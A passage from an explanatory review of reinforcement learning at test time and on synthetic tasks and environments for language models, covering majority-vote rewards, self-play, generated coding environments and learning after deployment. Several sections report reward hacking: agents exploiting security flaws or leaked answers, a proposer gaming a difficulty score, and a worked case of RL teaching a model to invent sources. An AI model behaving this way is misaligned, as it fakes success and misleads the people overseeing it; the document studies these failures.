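4. It also trains on a mixture of attempts at all the versions, with one vote for the whole mixture. This rewards it for giving the same answer however the question is worded.

The method improved maths scores more than voting on the original questions alone. On MATH500, the score of a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 64.0% to 85.0% with plain voting and to 90.3% with rewritten questions. Plain voting reached only 86.9% with twice as many attempts, so the advantage doesn't seem to come just from more computation at each step. The gains were much smaller on medical questions, where the score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% with plain voting and to 59.1% with rewritten questions.

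A reworded question is usually no easier than the original. Rewording can make a model more reliable on questions it sometimes gets right, but it doesn't provide the easier problems that let LADDER's model learn integrals it could not solve at all.

### Choosing practice from existing tasks

A developer may not need to write practice tasks if a large collection already exists. In *Learning on the Job* (2025), Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues assembled about 265,000 problems in maths, coding and general reasoning, each with a verifier. Their method, TTC-RL, chooses the most useful ones for a given target:

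1. The model reads the target and every task in the collection. Its internal activations turn each one into a list of numbers, and similar tasks get similar lists.
2. An algorithm called SIFT selects about 1,000 tasks.
3. The model makes 16 rollouts on each selected task, and GRPO updates its weights. It goes through the tasks twice, eight at a time, which takes 250 steps.
4. The model attempts the target.

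SIFT looks for tasks that are similar to the target but not to one another. For a single target, it tries to minimise

uncertainty = 1 − kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k

Here k lists how similar each chosen task is to the target, K is a table of how similar the chosen tasks are to one another, and I is the identity matrix. The constant λ, which Hübotter and colleagues set to 0.1, balances relevance against variety.

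Suppose tasks A and B each have a similarity of 0.8 to the target but are nearly identical, with a similarity of 0.99 to each other. Task C has a similarity of 0.6 to the target and only 0.2 to A. Choosing A reduces the uncertainty from 1 to 0.42. Adding B would reduce it only to 0.39, while adding C would reduce it to 0.22, so SIFT chooses C even though B is closer to the target.

Hübotter and colleagues compared this with general RL on 1,000 tasks chosen at random from the same collection. The table shows the average of the scores they report on seven benchmarks.

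| Model | Before training | Random tasks | Selected tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.3% | 46.9% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.5% | 29.8% | 31.8% |

Most of the improvement came from RL in general. For Qwen3-8B, training on random tasks produced 11 of the 15 points gained. Random tasks also did better than selected ones in 3 of the 21 comparisons. In one of these, on AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 47.5% with random tasks and 45.8% with selected ones.

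Random choice also worked better than SIFT when the model trained on only one task. Hübotter and colleagues suspect that SIFT picked a task very close to the test questions, and that overfitting to such a task does more harm than overfitting to a less related one. This is a risk for any developer with only a few practice tasks.

The scores are also somewhat inflated. Hübotter and colleagues tested the model every ten steps, averaged each group of three neighbouring results, and reported the highest average. A user who doesn't know the answers could not tell which version was best. This matters most for AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, so one lucky answer raises the score on a single test by 3 points. Reporting the highest average probably distorts the comparison between selected and random tasks less than it distorts the gains over the original model.

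Some of the apparent improvement could also come from learning to present answers in the expected format. To allow for this, Hübotter and colleagues calculate a minimum for the real gain:

real gain ≥ final accuracy − (initial accuracy ÷ initial share of readable answers)

If a model's score rises from 20% to 45%, but only 80% of its first answers were readable, then it got 20 / 80 = 25% of the readable ones right. Assuming its unreadable answers were no more likely to be right than its readable ones, the real gain is at least 45 − 25 = 20 points. By this measure, the improvements in reasoning were still substantial.

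In most of these tests, the model practised for a whole benchmark. When Hübotter and colleagues chose a separate set of tasks for each of the 30 questions in AIME 2025, the results improved further. Splitting a science benchmark into biology, chemistry and physics made almost no difference. Models that had practised for an unrelated benchmark did much worse than models that had practised for the one being tested, so a company might need a separate copy of the model for each kind of work.

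The selected tasks came from an existing collection, so they count as external data. Selection can reduce the amount of training a model needs, but only if someone has already collected suitable tasks. The collection may also have been too easy for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the strongest of the three models. On maths, it scored 64.8% after training on selected tasks, but 69.5% after training on the test questions themselves with majority votes as the reward.

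### Training on the target itself

A system can also practise on the target directly if its attempts receive graded scores. For example, a program that runs in 1,900 microseconds is better than one that takes 2,000, even if both are far from the record. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, used such scores to train gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one problem at a time. Their method, TTT-Discover, repeats these steps 50 times:

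1. A program picks eight solutions from a store of earlier ones. It favours those with high scores and those that have led to high scores, but gives a bonus to ones it has rarely tried.
2. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each of them, or 512 in total.
3. A verifier scores the attempts, and the program adds them to the store.
4. The weights shift towards the attempts that scored best.

A full run makes 25,600 rollouts and costs about $500, or 2 cents per rollout. At the end, Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the best solution and have no further use for the trained model.

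#### Favouring the best result

Ordinary RL tries to raise the average score, which is sensible when a model will do a task many times. A researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent solution and doesn't care how bad the other attempts are. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

log(average of e^(βR))

where R is an attempt's score and β controls how strongly the objective favours high scores. When β is close to zero, this is almost the same as maximising the average. As β grows, only the best attempt matters.

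Suppose four attempts score 0, 1, 1 and 2. The table shows how strongly each method would push the model towards or away from each attempt, ignoring a small penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

| Score | GRPO | TTT-Discover with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.41 | −0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 2 | +1.41 | +2.63 |

GRPO neither encourages nor discourages the two average attempts, while TTT-Discover discourages them almost as much as the worst one. No single value of β worked well throughout training, because a high value made it unstable at the start and a low one gave almost no signal later, when improvements were tiny. The method therefore adjusts β for each starting solution so that no update changes the model too much.

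#### Comparison with independent attempts

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also had the original model make 25,600 independent attempts at each problem, so that both methods had the same number of tries. Lower numbers are better in the first three rows and higher numbers in the last two.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | 25,600 independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
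| Erdős's minimum overlap problem | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| GPU program (microseconds) | 1,371 | None | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net coding contest | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from cell data | 0.64 | None | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The first two problems are open questions in mathematics, where a new construction can tighten a known limit. In Erdős's problem, many independent attempts by a cheap open model were alone enough to beat the earlier AI record. TTT-Discover fell short of the best earlier result on a second autocorrelation inequality and did not beat the best human entry in another GPU competition.

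TTT-Discover both trains the weights and lets the model build on earlier solutions, so comparing it with independent attempts doesn't show how much each change contributes. Yuksekgonul and colleagues measured the two effects separately on the GPU problem. The table gives the best program's running time in microseconds.

| | Every attempt starts afresh | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
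| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training for the average score | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training for the best score | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions produced most of the improvement without changing the weights. Training brought almost no improvement when every attempt started from scratch, and not much more when it aimed at the average score. But the model beat the human record of 1,371 only when it both built on earlier solutions and trained for the best score. These results come from one problem, and better tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

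On the cell data, too, training may have added little. OpenEvolve, a program that has a model repeatedly rewrite its best solutions without changing the model's weights, scored 0.70 with the same model and number of attempts, compared with 0.71 for TTT-Discover.

TTT-Discover works only with graded scores. Until AlphaProof finds a proof, every attempt at the target counts as a failure, so practising on the target alone would teach it nothing. It can learn from easier variants because it can succeed at some of them.

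#### Whether the practice transfers

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with a model of only 8 billion parameters. It builds on AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly improve programs while their weights stay fixed. ThetaEvolve adds RL on the target problem and penalises the model for returning a program that is already in the store. It found a slightly better packing of 26 circles in a square than AlphaEvolve did, with radii adding up to 2.63598 instead of 2.63586.

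Across two models and four problems, RL did better than the same search without training. Wang, Su and colleagues also tested models trained on one problem on others they had not seen, without further training. These models improved programs faster than the original model did. So practice on one target can teach a more general skill, such as improving a program step by step. A company that attempts many related problems might therefore benefit from keeping the trained weights.

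ThetaEvolve also set a record on the first autocorrelation inequality, but it started from AlphaEvolve's construction. TTT-Discover later beat that record from scratch.

### Majority votes as rewards

When nothing outside the model can check an answer, a developer can reward the model for giving its own most common answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer each test question 64 times. Each answer scored 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 if it didn't, and the model trained on 32 of the 64 answers.

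This worked surprisingly well on maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 without being given any correct answers. Models in this family improve unusually easily under RL, but a Llama model also more than doubled its score, from 4.6% to 10.0%. Models could become more accurate than the votes they started with, because a better model produces better votes in the next round.

The method did not always help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of hard science questions, and a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

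#### How a vote can reinforce an error

Majority voting relies on the correct answer being more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, with the rest spread thinly over many others. A label from a single attempt is right 30% of the time. With 64 votes, the correct answer wins only about 17% of the time, and with 1,000 votes it almost never wins. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Self-Harmony* that extra votes make the label worse in such cases.

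Training then makes the error more common. If 40% of the answers match the wrong label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +1.22 and every other answer, including the correct one, −0.82. The wrong answer therefore wins the next vote by a larger margin. Eventually, every attempt gives that answer, all the scores are equal, and learning stops. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle. Meanwhile, the model's answers agree with each other more often, so a developer with no correct answers to compare against could easily mistake the failure for success.

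Voting also causes trouble when a question has several correct answers, because it rewards only the most common one. In *MS-TTRL*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on problems such as working out which three-dimensional structures fit a set of observations. After training with majority votes, Qwen3-8B found only 9% of the valid structures. When the model instead checked each proposed structure against the observations, it found 57%, slightly more than after training on the correct labels. But on a set of maths problems with several solutions, a smaller model found fewer solutions after training with either method than it had before.

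#### Making votes more reliable

Self-Harmony has the model repeatedly answer both the original question and a reworded version. If an answer makes up a share p of the attempts at the original and q of the attempts at the reworded version, its score is the harmonic mean, 2pq/(p + q). The highest-scoring answer becomes the label. Suppose a wrong answer makes up 60% of attempts at the original but only 10% at the reworded version, while the correct answer makes up 30% of both. The wrong answer is more common overall, but it scores 0.17 and the correct answer scores 0.30. This method helps when the wording causes the error, but not when the model has learned something false that leads to the same mistake under any wording.

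Other methods try to base the reward on more than how common an answer is. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds checks with outside tools. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and trains the model away from answers that are probably wrong. Requiring strong agreement removes uncertain labels, but it can't catch a mistake that the model makes almost every time.

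There is still no good general way to predict when a majority vote will be right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) describes the lack of a formal account of this as an obstacle to designing better methods. Even a little external data can help. A developer who has correct answers to 20 questions could keep those questions out of training, and stop training as soon as the model's accuracy on them began to fall.

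## Generating practice for a whole domain

Every method in the previous section starts with a specific problem that someone wants to solve. A company that wants a model to keep accounts or repair software can't list all the problems in advance, because customers will keep bringing new ones. It has to generate practice for the whole domain and hope that the skill carries over to those new problems.

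Suppose an online shop wants a model to handle refunds. Its developer might go through these steps:

1. Someone describes the domain, including what customers ask for, the shop's rules and the tools that staff use.
2. A model writes tasks, such as refunding one item from an order with a discount code.
3. A model or an engineer builds the environment, here a copy of the shop's software with invented customers and orders. A program can reset it, so every rollout starts from the same state.
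4. A model writes the verifier. For a refund, this can be a program that checks that the right amount went to the right customer and that nothing else in the database changed.
5. The model in training attempts each task several times, and the developer discards tasks that it always or never solves.
6. The model trains on the remaining tasks by RL.

Step 5 saves computation, since such tasks give GRPO nothing to learn from, but it also discards some useful tasks. *Sage-Med* (2026), a report on a medical model, prioritizes questions that the model answers correctly in two to six out of eight attempts. A question the model gets right half the time meets this standard 93% of the time, while one it gets right 10% of the time meets it only 19% of the time, though the model may have more to learn from the harder question. A task the model never solves may be broken rather than hard, and the success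 rate alone can't show which.

### Starting from a written definition

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data RL*, tested how much a model can learn when people supply only a definition of the task, meaning a description and the formats of the questions and answers. The model in training was Qwen2.5-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the practice questions. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o picks keywords from the definition, and a search program uses them to find relevant passages in a library such as Wikipedia.
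2. GPT-4o writes 500 questions based on the passages. It typically answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label.
3. Qwen tries each question once. GPT-4o then writes harder versions of the ones Qwen got right and easier versions of the ones it got wrong.
4. Qwen answers every question many more times, and the program keeps the 500 with the lowest success rates above zero.
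5. Qwen trains on those 500 questions with GRPO.

The table compares this with RL on questions written by people. The full human-written sets have about 7,500 questions for each maths test and more than 10,000 for each medical test.

| Test | Before training | 500 synthetic questions | 500 human questions | Full human set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 62.5% | 91.7% | 91.2% | 92.1% |
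| MATH (competition maths) | 63.0% | 71.7% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 42.5% | 53.4% | 53.3% | 58.1% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 53.0% | 61.9% | 64.4% | 61.4% |
| MedNLI (clinical notes) | 72.5% | 85.1% | 88.0% | 88.5% |

Synthetic questions worked as well as the same number of human-written ones in maths and logic, but led to scores about 3 points lower in medicine. Scores rose from 74.7% to 92.4% on questions about consumer contracts and from 59.5% to 73.2% on a finance exam.

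The gains are much smaller when measured against the version of Qwen2.5-7B that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. That version scored 88.8% on GSM8K, and the model trained on synthetic questions beat it by 2.9 points. Its gain over the base model, which has had pretraining but little practice at answering questions, was 29.2 points. Across all eight tests, its advantage over the instruction-trained version ranges from 0.2 to 6 points.

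GPT-4o also brought in knowledge from its own training, which counts as external data. It scored 91.5% on MedQA, far above Qwen. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the instruction-following version of Qwen writing the questions. Six of the eight results changed by less than a point, while MedQA fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K by 1.9. The trained model did better than the model that wrote its questions on six of the eight tests and about as well on the other two. The second experiment is better evidence that a model can prepare practice for itself, because it didn't use a stronger model.

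Doubling the number of questions to 1,000 raised the score by only 0.1 points on both maths tests, 0.8 on LogiQA and 1.6 on MedQA. A small Llama base model did not improve with either human or synthetic questions, though its instruction-following version did. RL seems mostly to have strengthened abilities the models already had, as with the model that trained on a single maths problem.

Variety was harder to get than quantity. Given one example question about the degree of a polynomial, GPT-4o wrote more questions about the degrees of polynomials. Guo and colleagues fixed this by having it first describe the general type of problem, then write questions from both the description and the example. When both versions started from 100 human examples, the score on MATH was 72.0% with the description and 65.0% without it.

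### Environments written by models

An agent that works with software needs somewhere to act as well as a question to answer. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek-AI describes how groups of models build such environments for coding:

1. One agent starts from a public code repository or a real coding session. It confirms that the software runs in an isolated container and that a program can check the work, and then designs a task.
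2. Another agent installs what the task needs, writes the tests and removes anything that would give away the solution.
3. Several other agents attempt the task.
4. An inspecting agent reads their attempts and looks for factual errors, tests that don't match the instructions, and ways to cheat.
5. A repair agent fixes any faults and adjusts the difficulty, and the task goes back for another check.

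DeepSeek-AI also trains its model to write better tasks, rewarding it based on their difficulty and correctness. It kept a standard training algorithm and attributes "essentially all" of the gains from this stage to better synthetic data and environments. But scores kept rising as RL ran longer, so some of the gains came from more computation. The tasks also draw on external data, from public code and from sessions and failures that employees and partners submitted.

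Other developers get their verifiers in different ways. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes inserting bugs into working software and writing a matching complaint for each. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments, such as shops and travel services, each with a database that a program can inspect. In *SynthTools* (2025), a language model simulates the software's responses. After removing tools that the model could not imitate reliably, the developers had 6,800 environments and 79,925 tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, notes that each kind of check works only in its own domain, so there is no common standard for a correct environment.

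#### How many of them work

Many generated environments are faulty. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked, model-written websites could be completed. An agent scores zero on the rest whatever it does. Training on checked environments produced better agents.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, examined TMax, a set of about 15,000 generated tasks that an agent does by typing commands. More than 60% had at least one fault, such as a weak verifier or unclear instructions. They dropped these tasks and any that GPT-5.4 failed twice, which left about 3,500. On two outside benchmarks, the improvement from RL was 30% and 106% larger with the remaining tasks than with the full set. Part of this difference may come from a penalty for repetitive behaviour, which they added at the same time.

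A common check, used in *Envs-FORGE* (2026), is to have a model write a solution along with the task and keep the task only if the solution passes the task's tests. This shows that the task can be solved, but not that its tests reject wrong answers. Agents do find such gaps, and DeepSeek-AI often saw reward hacking during training, including agents that exploited recently disclosed security flaws or found leaked answers on a software package server.

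#### What they add on other tests

A model can improve greatly on generated tasks without improving much on tasks that people wrote. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, 2026) generated 3,255 command-line tasks, kept only those that OpenAI's o3 model could solve, and used them to train three small models. The table shows the models' scores before and after training.

| Model | New generated tasks | TerminalBench 2.0 (written by people) |
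|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% → 53.3% | 2.2% → 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 42.6% → 59.0% | 1.1% → 6.7% |

TerminalBench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, so Qwen2.5-7B's improvement on it is equivalent to solving about one more task. The human-written tasks may have been too hard for such small models, but results on the generated tasks were clearly a misleading measure of progress.

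Larger models have shown better transfer. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that RL on synthetic agent tasks alone substantially improved scores on three outside tool-use benchmarks. An earlier version of the model solved only 12% of a sample of 50 of these tasks, so they were hard enough to learn from.

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) covers 40 professional fields. Experts described how they work, and models built 16,665 environments from those descriptions and real files from the web. A base model with 35 billion parameters improved from 45.5 to 73.6 on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work. A 27-billion-parameter model that had already received further training improved only from 79.4 to 82.4. Both models learned by imitating other agents' attempts rather than by RL, so the results show that the environments are useful but not how well RL would work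 in them.

In the same project, two kinds of verifier worked better together than either did alone. A program checked exact values in the finished files, and a language model judged quality. The researchers made three sets of 1,000 attempts, selected by the program's score, the judge's score or the average of both. The model trained on the set selected by the average scored 22.1 on a benchmark of long tasks, compared with 14.9 for the model trained on the program's set and 15.6 for the one trained on the judge's.

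### Models that set their own tasks

In self-play, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and both improve through RL. The aim is to keep the tasks at the right difficulty as the solver gets better.

#### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves tasks based on short Python programs. As the proposer, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it sees part of this and has to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits several examples. Python then checks the answer. The system started with only one example, a program that returns its input.

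If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

If the solver attempts each task eight times, a task it solves four times earns a reward of 0.5, and one it solves once earns 0.875. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to tasks the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

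Self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size that had learned by RL from human-written problems. Among the coding models, the gain grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points from self-play, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written maths problems.

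#### Whether the gains last

R-Zero applies self-play to questions that a program can't check by using the solver's most common answer as the label. It therefore has the same weakness as the majority voting in the previous section. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) explains that R-Zero, Absolute Zero and similar systems improve quickly but become unstable after a few rounds as the proposer drifts towards trivial or impossible tasks.

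*R-Diverse* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained with R-Zero averaged 49.1 on maths after three rounds but 42.9 after five. The R-Diverse method penalises the proposer for repeating old problems or testing the same skill in a different form. With this method, the score rose in every round and reached 52.6. The same team ran both methods and may have tuned its own more carefully.

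Model size may also matter. In *Tool-R0* (2026), small models usually peaked around the third round, while a larger one was still improving after five. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that answers questions about images was also still improving after five rounds. But five rounds are too few to show that the gains will last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites research that found that collapse is the normal result unless something controls which tasks enter the training set and ties the reward to reality. One remedy, from *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), is to show the proposer a few human examples.

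In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 maths problems in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses. For each unsolved problem, a proposer wrote an easier related one. Another copy of the model, the guide, scored the new problem for relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was the guide's score multiplied by a score for difficulty.

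Without the guide, the proposer learned to exploit the difficulty score. It wrote convoluted statements nearly ten times as long as the originals, most of which ended in a string of alternatives ("A or B or C"). These were hard but taught the solver little. The full method's solve rate levelled off at an estimated 67.1%, compared with 65.5% without the guide. The estimates vary by about 1.1 points, so the guide's benefit could be small. Both versions did clearly better than RL on the original problems alone.

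Using a fixed proposer, as AlphaProof does, also beat plain RL but did worse than training the proposer. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the fixed proposer wrote.

The small model eventually solved more problems than a related model with 671 billion parameters did in four attempts per problem, but by then it had made around 1,900 attempts per original problem, counting those on the practice problems. The scores also cover only problems in the training set, so they don't show how well the skill transfers to other problems.

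In one version, the proposer saw no unsolved problems and had no guide. It wrote many suitably difficult tasks, but the solver did no better on the original problems than with plain RL. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor way to choose practice tasks. A developer preparing a model for a whole field probably needs a collection of real problems, even ones with no known answers, to keep the generated tasks relevant.

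### Many cheap tasks or fewer costly ones

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that AI companies should favour quality over quantity. They wrote it for Mechanize, which sells RL environments, so they have a financial interest in the conclusion. Their argument compares the cost of making a task with the cost of training on it. Suppose each rollout uses 500,000 tokens, which the company could otherwise sell for $15 per million, and the model makes 64 rollouts per task. One training run then costs

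0.5 × $15 × 64 = $480 per task

If the company uses the task in five runs, it spends $2,400 on computation. Buying a $100 task to save money would make little sense if the task's poor quality wasted much of that $2,400. In August 2025, they predicted that companies would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

The figure depends heavily on the number of rollouts. With the 16 per question that DeepSeek-AI used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the total falls to $600. The sale price of tokens also overstates the cost if the company couldn't have sold them all. Still, it makes sense to spend more on the tasks as rollouts get more expensive.

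Instead of paying people to make the tasks, a company can spend the money on having models test and repair each one, as DeepSeek-AI does. At the same $15 per million tokens, $100 would pay for about 13 test attempts of 500,000 tokens each.

Experiments support Mechanize's preference for quality but not for craftsmanship. Yao and colleagues filtered TMax automatically and got better results from less than a third of it. In *Meta-Task* (2026), a model that imitated 3,221 attempts selected with extra filtering by a language model did 3.3 points better than one that imitated 5,004 attempts selected without it.

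Variety also helps, and adding it can take little work. *ReSyn* (2026) found that spreading the same number of examples over more environments improved results substantially. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four kinds did better on maths than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports that combining 50 basic environments in different ways worked about as well as training on 300 separate environments.

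People probably help most where a model can't recognize good work. An accountant could spend a day writing one elaborate task, or spend it describing common mistakes and how to spot them. Models could then turn that description into hundreds of tasks. The second seems a better use of the day if models can follow the description reliably, which they may not be able to do in fields without an inexpensive simulator or a good verifier.

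### Learning to adapt without retraining

Even if practice takes little work to generate, the work adds up when every new domain needs its own. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, also written for Mechanize, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that RL across thousands of varied environments will remove this need by producing models that adapt quickly to new tasks. They compare this to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, which could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt.

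They base their estimate of how much practice this would take on DeepSeek-R1, which they say trained on about 600,000 maths problems. A person spending five minutes on each problem would need about six years of continuous work. Using a thousand times more computation in the same way would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. They suggest taking these tasks from existing software. A model would receive a detailed specification of a program and write one that behaves identically, and the original could be used to check the result. They doubt that this would be enough to teach management or open-ended planning.

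The estimate is hard to reconcile with their case for expensive tasks. If the average task takes a person eight hours, 6,000 years comes to about 6.6 million tasks, which would cost about $16 billion at $2,400 each. Training at this scale would probably require generating the tasks automatically.

#### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind tested the idea before language models became the main focus of such work. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained an agent called AdA in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has a goal and its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might be replaced by a purple cube when they come near each other.

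The training encouraged the agent to experiment:

1. A program draws tasks at random and keeps those at the edge of the agent's ability.
2. The agent gets one to six trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials, but the agent's memory does not.
3. RL rewards success, so the agent benefits from using early trials to discover the rules.
4. The program clears the agent's memory and gives it another task.

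Bauer and colleagues then fixed the weights and tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks, comparing its scores with those of a version that had trained on the test tasks. AdA reached 80% of that version's score on 40% of the tasks in its first trial, and on 72% by its thirteenth, after less than nine minutes of play. On 30 other tasks that people had designed, AdA and human players improved at about the same pace.

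AdA learned quickly in new tasks only after very long training. It received 7.5 observations a second, so if each counts as one step, the first four billion steps alone amount to about 17 years of play. The new tasks also used the same world and kinds of rule as the training tasks, so AdA had learned how to experiment in XLand, which is much narrower than learning how to learn in general.

#### Evidence from language models

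GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether the model's fast learning came from broad RL, from pretraining or from practice on similar games.

Yao and colleagues argue that RL mostly teaches general habits, such as inspecting files before acting, checking results and abandoning an approach that isn't working, while individual skills, such as using a particular command, come mainly from earlier training. In their tests, an agent's habits predicted success with a score of 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The skills it used scored only about 0.55. Good habits should help in almost any new environment, which is encouraging for the hypothesis. However, the link between habits and success is a correlation, and good habits can't replace knowledge that the model lacks.

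Some of what models learn is tied to the software they practise with. In *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents*, one model learned by imitating attempts made in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and another by imitating attempts made in OpenClaw, a similar tool. When both took a test in Claude Code, the first scored 24.2 and the second 16.1. On a different test in OpenClaw, the second scored 6.2 points higher than the first. A model that adapted easily to new tools should have been less affected by the change. But both models learned by imitation, from only 8,000 attempts each, so the result is weak evidence about RL across thousands of environments.

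A stronger test would train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total computation, and then give each copy repeated attempts at tasks from a new domain. If variety only adds knowledge, the copies trained on more environments should score higher on the first attempt. If it also teaches them to adapt, their scores should rise faster from one attempt to the next. *ReSyn* varied the number of environments, but the improvement it reports in final scores could come from added knowledge or from faster adaptation.

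## Learning during deployment

The Adaptive Agent and GPT-6 Astra can adapt to an unfamiliar task without changing their weights, but that learning is temporary. A model that kept learning after release could practise on its users' actual tasks, which no generated task matches exactly. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this continued learning from saving conversations to train a later model, which does not improve the system already in use.

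### How people learn at work

Greenblatt's best guess, in 2025, was that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Sometimes a colleague tells them, and sometimes they judge the result themselves. He compares the adjustment to an RL update in the brain. AI systems could learn the same way, but he thinks this would currently work less well because they judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each update. He considers both differences of degree and says AI systems are improving at both.

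A model that judges its work correctly most of the time can still learn bad behavior from RL, because training will reinforce the bad work it wrongly approves. Suppose 60% of a model's reports are good, and the model approves 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. About 87% of the approved reports are then good. But suppose also that 2% of all the reports are bad ones that cite an invented source so convincingly that the model always approves them. RL strengthens whatever scores best, so it will favor these reports over good ones, which are approved only 90% of the time. With enough training, the model could end up inventing a source in every report.

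Learning little from each update is also a bigger problem after release. Before release, a developer can have the model attempt a task 16 times from the same starting point and compare the results, but after release the model usually gets one attempt. A single attempt gives GRPO no training signal, because GRPO compares each score with the group's mean, and the mean of one score is the score itself. The customer may never say whether the answer helped, and a problem with a contract may take months to appear.

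Updating weights during deployment also creates practical problems. An update that teaches one skill can damage others, so the developer has to test every new version for both safety and ability. If all users share the same weights, one company's secrets could leak to another. If every user has their own, the developer has to store and run many different models. Greenblatt thought in 2025 that companies could already update weights continually, but that it would take a lot of tedious work for a modest gain while easier improvements were available. That reason for holding off gets weaker as companies use up the easier improvements.

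### Context, notes and weights

A system can keep its experience in its context, in written notes or in its weights.

| | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The model can learn from a single example | Memory use grows with every token |
| Notes | They take little space, and people can read and correct them | Some skills are hard to put into words |
| Weights | The model needs no extra text or memory when it works | Training takes many examples and can erase other skills |

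In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much a model stores per token in context and in training. His example is Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion 16-bit parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Training: 70 billion × 16 ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token

Context: 320 KB ≈ 2.62 million bits per token

The ratio is about 35 million, as he says. The 320 KB figure is also correct, since each of the model's 80 layers stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token.

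However, the ratio measures how much memory the model uses rather than how much it learns. The model computes everything it stores in context from the text and its own weights, so the stored data can't add more information about the world than the text contains. Ord estimates that this is at most about 16 bits per token, which reduces the ratio from 35 million to around 200. The larger figure is still useful for working out how much memory a context needs. At 320 KB per token, a context of about 430,000 tokens takes up as much memory as the model's 140 gigabytes of weights.

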